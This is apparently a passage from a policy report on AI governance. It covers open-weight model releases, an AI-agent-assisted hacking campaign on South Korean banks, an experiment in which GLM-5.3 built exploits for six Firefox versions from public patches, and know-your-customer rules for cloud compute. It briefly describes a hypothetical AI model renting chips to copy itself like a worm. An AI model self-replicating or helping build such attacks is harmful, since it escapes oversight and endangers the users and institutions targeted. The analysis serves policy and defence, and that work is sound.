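A serial number lets police trace a pistol to its first buyer. A developer could similarly hide a different mark in each recipient's copy of a model, but further training or compression might erase it. A mark that survived would identify who leaked the model but not who was using it. ATF can also take a gun from someone who should not have it, whereas deleting one copy of a model leaves the others intact.

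Foreign gun makers need a licensed importer to sell in the United States, and customs officers can inspect their shipments. Moonshot does not need an importer, because Americans can download its models directly. Someone could also carry Kimi K3's weights across a border on a portable drive.

A US licence would therefore bind American developers much more tightly than Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure is Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the closed frontier at its release on 1 December. K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three months ahead of Ergo. If American law had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, and courts had allowed that, anyone refused access to it could have downloaded K3.1 Pro instead. Such a law would do more good if an American company were about to publish something better than any foreign open-weight model. According to Mozilla,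 Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

A hacker used a free Chinese tool to raid South Korean financial firms between late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identifies the tool as ARTEX, an open-source AI agent designed to test a system's defences by attacking it.

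ARTEX needs a language model to work. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the hacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, probably through a reseller. The hacker also ran sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so finding it on the hacker's servers does not prove that Claude carried out the attacks. According to Avis, the hacker did ask Claude for help finding Telegram groups where the stolen data might sell.

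Two of the models used in these attacks were open-weight, but the hacker seems to have used DeepSeek's as a paying customer of a reseller, which could have checked who the hacker was. A strict reseller might have turned the hacker away, but the hacker could then have looked for a laxer one, or rented computers and run the downloaded weights. The hacker had no such alternative with Grok, so a customer check could have blocked that part of the toolkit. It probably would not have prevented the whole campaign.

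ARTEX also shows how little a developer can do once a tool is public. After security firms linked ARTEX to the attacks, its developer made it closed-source and said there would be no more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub also came down, but people who had already downloaded ARTEX could keep using it.

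Moon (2026) reports in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that CrowdStrike partly blamed weak security. If so, better-defended banks might have kept out the same hacker using the same models.

### What a few months are worth

Keeping the best models closed for a while can be useful even if equally capable open ones are certain to follow. According to Fasano and colleagues, Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic restricted it to trusted defenders in April, and GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, arrived about four months later. Without the restriction, attackers could have started looking for flaws at the same time as the defenders.

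But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send it to users, leaving an interval called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an attacker could use this gap. They gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out, and up to 48 hours to find a way to break in.

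GLM-5.3 broke into all six. It built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, which failed, but they do not rule out that a better model could succeed.

A delay of several months is valuable only if software makers use it to get fixes onto people's machines. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Hospitals and power companies often take far longer than browsers to install updates, so they would benefit most from a longer delay and are probably least able to use a short one.

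### Who can afford to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and K3.1 Pro is about the same size. Running such a model takes a set of specialised chips that few people own. Needing these chips deters casual users in a way that needing a 3D printer does not.

Serious criminals can afford these attacks. Each successful attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing, which a gang could recover from a single victim. Building the system cost Ament and colleagues more than $100,000, including their experiments, but a gang could reuse it.

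People who cannot afford the chips can pay a company that runs the model for them, as the hacker in South Korea apparently did, or rent the chips from a cloud provider. The high cost of hardware may therefore bring back an intermediary that publishing the weights removed. But that intermediary still has to look for misuse. Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as real attackers would, and none of the companies serving GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, refused them or raised an alarm.

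### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights argue that people should be able to own the technology they depend on. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to interest commercial developers. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla also found that in September the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60 percent as much.

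Owning a copy of the model also protects users from sudden decisions in Washington. When the Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, British hospitals lost access overnight. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have been affected. This protection is probably the strongest reason for governments outside the United States and China to want open weights.

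Moonshot argues that openness also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The Firefox experiment supports this. GLM-5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw to get through the protections in the latest versions of Firefox. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Defenders without access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's security programmes could do similar work with an open-weight model.

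Some of these benefits do not require publishing the most powerful models. A model small enough to examine cassava leaves on a phone would fall well below any sensible threshold for frontier AI. The argument from independence does apply to frontier models, because a hospital or security team has good reason to want the best model it can run. But Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and a developer who publishes too early cannot undo the release.

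A compromise could build on Moonshot's own policy. According to Maier, Moonshot does not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what is already available, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A government could require developers to wait until comparable closed models have been available for a set period before publishing weights. It would need independent tests to enforce the rule, and China's cooperation to apply it to Moonshot. The waiting period would help most against hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair software. It would help much less against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because vaccines and treatments usually take far longer to develop than software patches.

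## Identity checks for cloud computing customers

Several proposals would apply customer checks to computing power, because anyone can copy a published model for free but not the chips used to train it. New York's and California's printer laws similarly focus on the 3D printer rather than the gun file. Large clusters of AI chips are far rarer than 3D printers, and the cloud companies that rent them out already know how much each customer uses.

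### Egan and Heim's scheme

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out a detailed version in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, US export rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips over the internet. American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were. The scheme would have worked like this:

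1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total arithmetic operations, that only developers of frontier models are likely to reach.
2. Cloud companies work out from their billing records which customers have reached it.
3. They verify those customers' identities, look for signs of fraud and keep records.
4. They report customers who match the government's high-risk profiles to the Commerce Department, and refuse service to any that the government bars.

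Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into operations with simple arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that capacity, a training run needs about 69 million chip-hours to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. No cloud company could overlook a run of that size, which would occupy 30,000 chips for roughly three months.

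Egan and Heim thought this would improve on chip export controls alone. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot take it back or see what the owner does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut that customer off at any time. The government could therefore leave small customers alone and restrict only the largest uses. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, proposed in a bill in Congress that July, because it would cost American companies business and push China to develop its own supply.

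A cloud company can cut off a customer, but it cannot take back a model once the customer has finished training it and downloaded the weights. Cutting off a customer is therefore useful only before training is done, so the company has to check the customer's identity early.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The federal government began working on identity checks for cloud customers before ChatGPT was released. President Trump ordered the checks on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to track internet users. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report the training of large models.

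The Commerce Department combined the two in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud companies to write and follow a programme for identifying foreign customers. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers run such programmes and report on the programmes to the department, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*.

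Both cloud companies and resellers would have had to report foreigners' large training runs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) quotes the duty as covering any transaction that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with abilities useful for cyberattacks. A company that rents out chips would find this test difficult to apply, because it would have to predict what an unfinished model might be able to do. Egan and Heim's count of operations would be much easier to apply.

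The department would also have gained the power to take special measures restricting or banning cloud access for particular foreigners or for people in particular countries, as the National Law Review explains. These bans would have been similar to gun law's barred categories, although officials would have chosen whom to bar.

Industry groups objected strongly. Slack, Duffy and colleagues write in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule's definition of cloud services included content delivery networks, proxy services and the system that looks up website addresses. Few of those services have anything to do with training AI. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, called the scope far too broad and said the Commerce Department had almost no evidence that the checks would work. Companies also cannot tell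 which customers are foreign without asking all of them, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

The department seems never to have finished the rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the training reports lost their basis but the identity checks did not. AGORA's policy tracker entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and another tracker's entry, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, records no step after the comment period closed.

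California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer, American or foreign, who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, ask what the computing was for, and be able to shut the work down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

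### Chinese companies and rented chips

Since then, the US government has focused on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's old advisory opinions on remote access treated rented computing power as outside export law, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company that needed a licence to buy a chip could therefore rent it without a licence.

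The Remote Access Security Act would let the department license remote access itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). An earlier version had died in the Senate (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, complained that China could evade the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

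Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee handling the Remote Access Security Act, backed adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the group includes that Act.

The department acted first, with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips if the shipper knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance,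 a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule controls shipments of chips, and the department has not declared that renting a chip is an export. Because the rule is aimed at data centres abroad, it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such rentals. The rule also formally repealed the January 2025 control on model weights.

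A rule that penalises only what a seller knows can reward sellers who don't ask, as gun law did before background checks. The department anticipated this in its requirement that data centres and chip exporters perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns them, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It had already made customer checks a condition of approval for sales of some chips to China in January 2026, when it began considering those sales individually instead of refusing them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

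| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Federal proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 | Federal rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Providers of computing power | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Operators of large clusters | Chip exporters and data centres |
| Who gets checked | Customers above a computing threshold | Foreign customers | Customers who could train a covered model | Companies that may have headquarters or a parent in an embargoed country or Macau |
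| Covers Americans | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the parent company is in one of those places |
| Status in December 2026 | A proposal | Not finalised | Vetoed | In force |

### A cloud company and a gun dealer

Cloud computing suits a licensing scheme better than gun retail does. A handful of companies rent out most of the largest clusters, and when Egan and Heim were writing, most cloud providers were American. A regulator could inspect all the large providers every year, whereas a typical gun dealer might go nine years without an inspection.

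Chips are also easy to count. Each one can carry a serial number, and its maker can record who bought it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register that would follow each chip from the factory to its user. Congress has forbidden a register like that for ordinary guns, but chips belong mostly to companies, so a list of them would reveal much less about private citizens. A cloud company also has to meter its chips to bill for them, while ATF cannot require gun dealers to count their stock.

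The comparison is weaker for developers who own their chips, because they have no seller to check them each time they start a training run. Gun law has a similar gap for people who make guns for their own use. Egan and Heim suggest that big technology companies could monitor and record their own use, but that relies on companies to report themselves. A law that applies directly to developers, like the FRONTIER Act, would cover both owners and renters. Regulators could then use cloud records to find developers who rented a huge cluster and failed to register.

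### Training a model and running one

A check on large customers controls who can make a frontier model but does much less to control who can use one, because running a finished model takes so few chips. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold a copy, though running it well would take somewhat more.

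| Task or limit | H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 operations in about three months | 30,000 |
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 760 |
| Holding one copy of Kimi K3 | 18 |

A customer who rents two dozen chips looks like thousands of other businesses. The provider cannot tell from the bill whether the customer is running software for a hospital or attacking one, and many attacks need even less computing power. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, each of GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox took about 500 chip-hours, compared with 69 million for the training run. A threshold low enough to cover such an attacker would also cover nearly everyone who rents an AI chip.

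The November rule falls between the two. The department says it wants to hinder the training of advanced models, but 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore also affects companies that train smaller models or serve finished ones to many users. A data centre could still run about 40 copies of Kimi K3 for Chinese customers without exceeding the threshold and needing a licence.

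Egan and Heim limited their scheme to the development of models and left large-scale use for later work. The identity programmes in the 2024 proposal would have done more about use, because they did not need a computing threshold. After an attack, investigators could have asked a cloud company which foreign customer had rented the server. But ITIF, a technology think tank, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that this would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-backed hackers who got into American infrastructure with valid accounts. It also feared that the paperwork would take staff away from looking for attacks. The objection is strong for skilled spies, but identity records would probably help more with ordinary criminals, who make more mistakes.

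An identity check might also catch an AI model that tries to rent computing power to copy itself. Egan and Heim mention such a model, which would spread like a computer worm, and suggest that cloud companies confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account. A runaway model might need only a few chips, so this check would have to cover small customers too.

Controls on training also don't help with a model that is already public, such as Kimi K3. They could still delay the next model if its developer depends on rented chips that an American rule could cover.

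### Several providers and foreign clouds

A developer could avoid the threshold by dividing a training run among several cloud companies. Using their chips simultaneously slows the work, because the chips must constantly exchange results over long distances, although engineers are getting better at reducing the delay. A simpler method is to train for a month at one company, save the unfinished weights and continue at another. If the developer split the run equally among three companies, each would see only a third of the operations.

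Gun law has the same problem, because someone who buys one pistol at each of two shops avoids the report on multiple sales. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies cooperate with one another and with the government, and they ask for official guidance on how to share information without breaking antitrust law. That could work if companies start reporting well below the level of computing that worries the government, so that somebody can add up a customer's use across companies. A customer using a different front company each time would be harder to catch.

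The November rule partly deals with splitting by counting "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share work over a network. But a company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators may stay under the limit at every one.

Customers can also go to a cloud company outside the United States. Egan and Heim expected American influence over the chip supply to help persuade other countries to adopt similar checks. The November rule uses that influence directly, because a foreign data centre that wants American chips has to consider whom it serves. The department now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, because it thinks the risk of diversion there is unusually high. These rules don't affect a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and strict rules give Chinese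 companies another reason to make such chips.

### What the cloud company has to find out

Egan and Heim argue that their approach involves no loss of privacy, because cloud companies already have the usage data. This is true of counting chip-hours, but a cloud company cannot tell from the count whether a customer is running a language model or a weather simulation, so it would have to ask the customer or inspect the work. It may also have to collect new documents to verify identities. A high threshold limits both problems to a small number of large businesses, which is a good argument for Egan and Heim's version over the 2024 proposal.

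Checking who owns a business customer can be harder than checking a passport. A company in Singapore may belong to a holding company elsewhere that has a Chinese parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer operates. But Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which discusses a separate export rule on ownership, warns that European privacy law and a Chinese law against foreign sanctions might prohibit companies from obtaining the information. A government register of verified companies would spare each cloud provider from repeating the investigation, as ATF's licence lookup does for gun dealers.

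### Thresholds that age

Any threshold set as a fixed number of operations will go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want the ability to halt dangerous training worldwide, suggest basing each new threshold on a broad set of ability tests. When a new model matched an earlier model's scores with less computing, regulators would lower the threshold. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a full new law.

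This is better than the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which officials could only raise. But each time officials lowered the threshold, the checks would cover more customers, including universities and ordinary companies with no interest in dangerous models. If training a model with a given dangerous ability eventually took only a few hundred chips, regulators would have to check a large part of the cloud market or give up on controlling that ability through computing power. The check is most useful for the newest and most expensive models, and it can help control any one ability only for a limited time, which nobody can predict.
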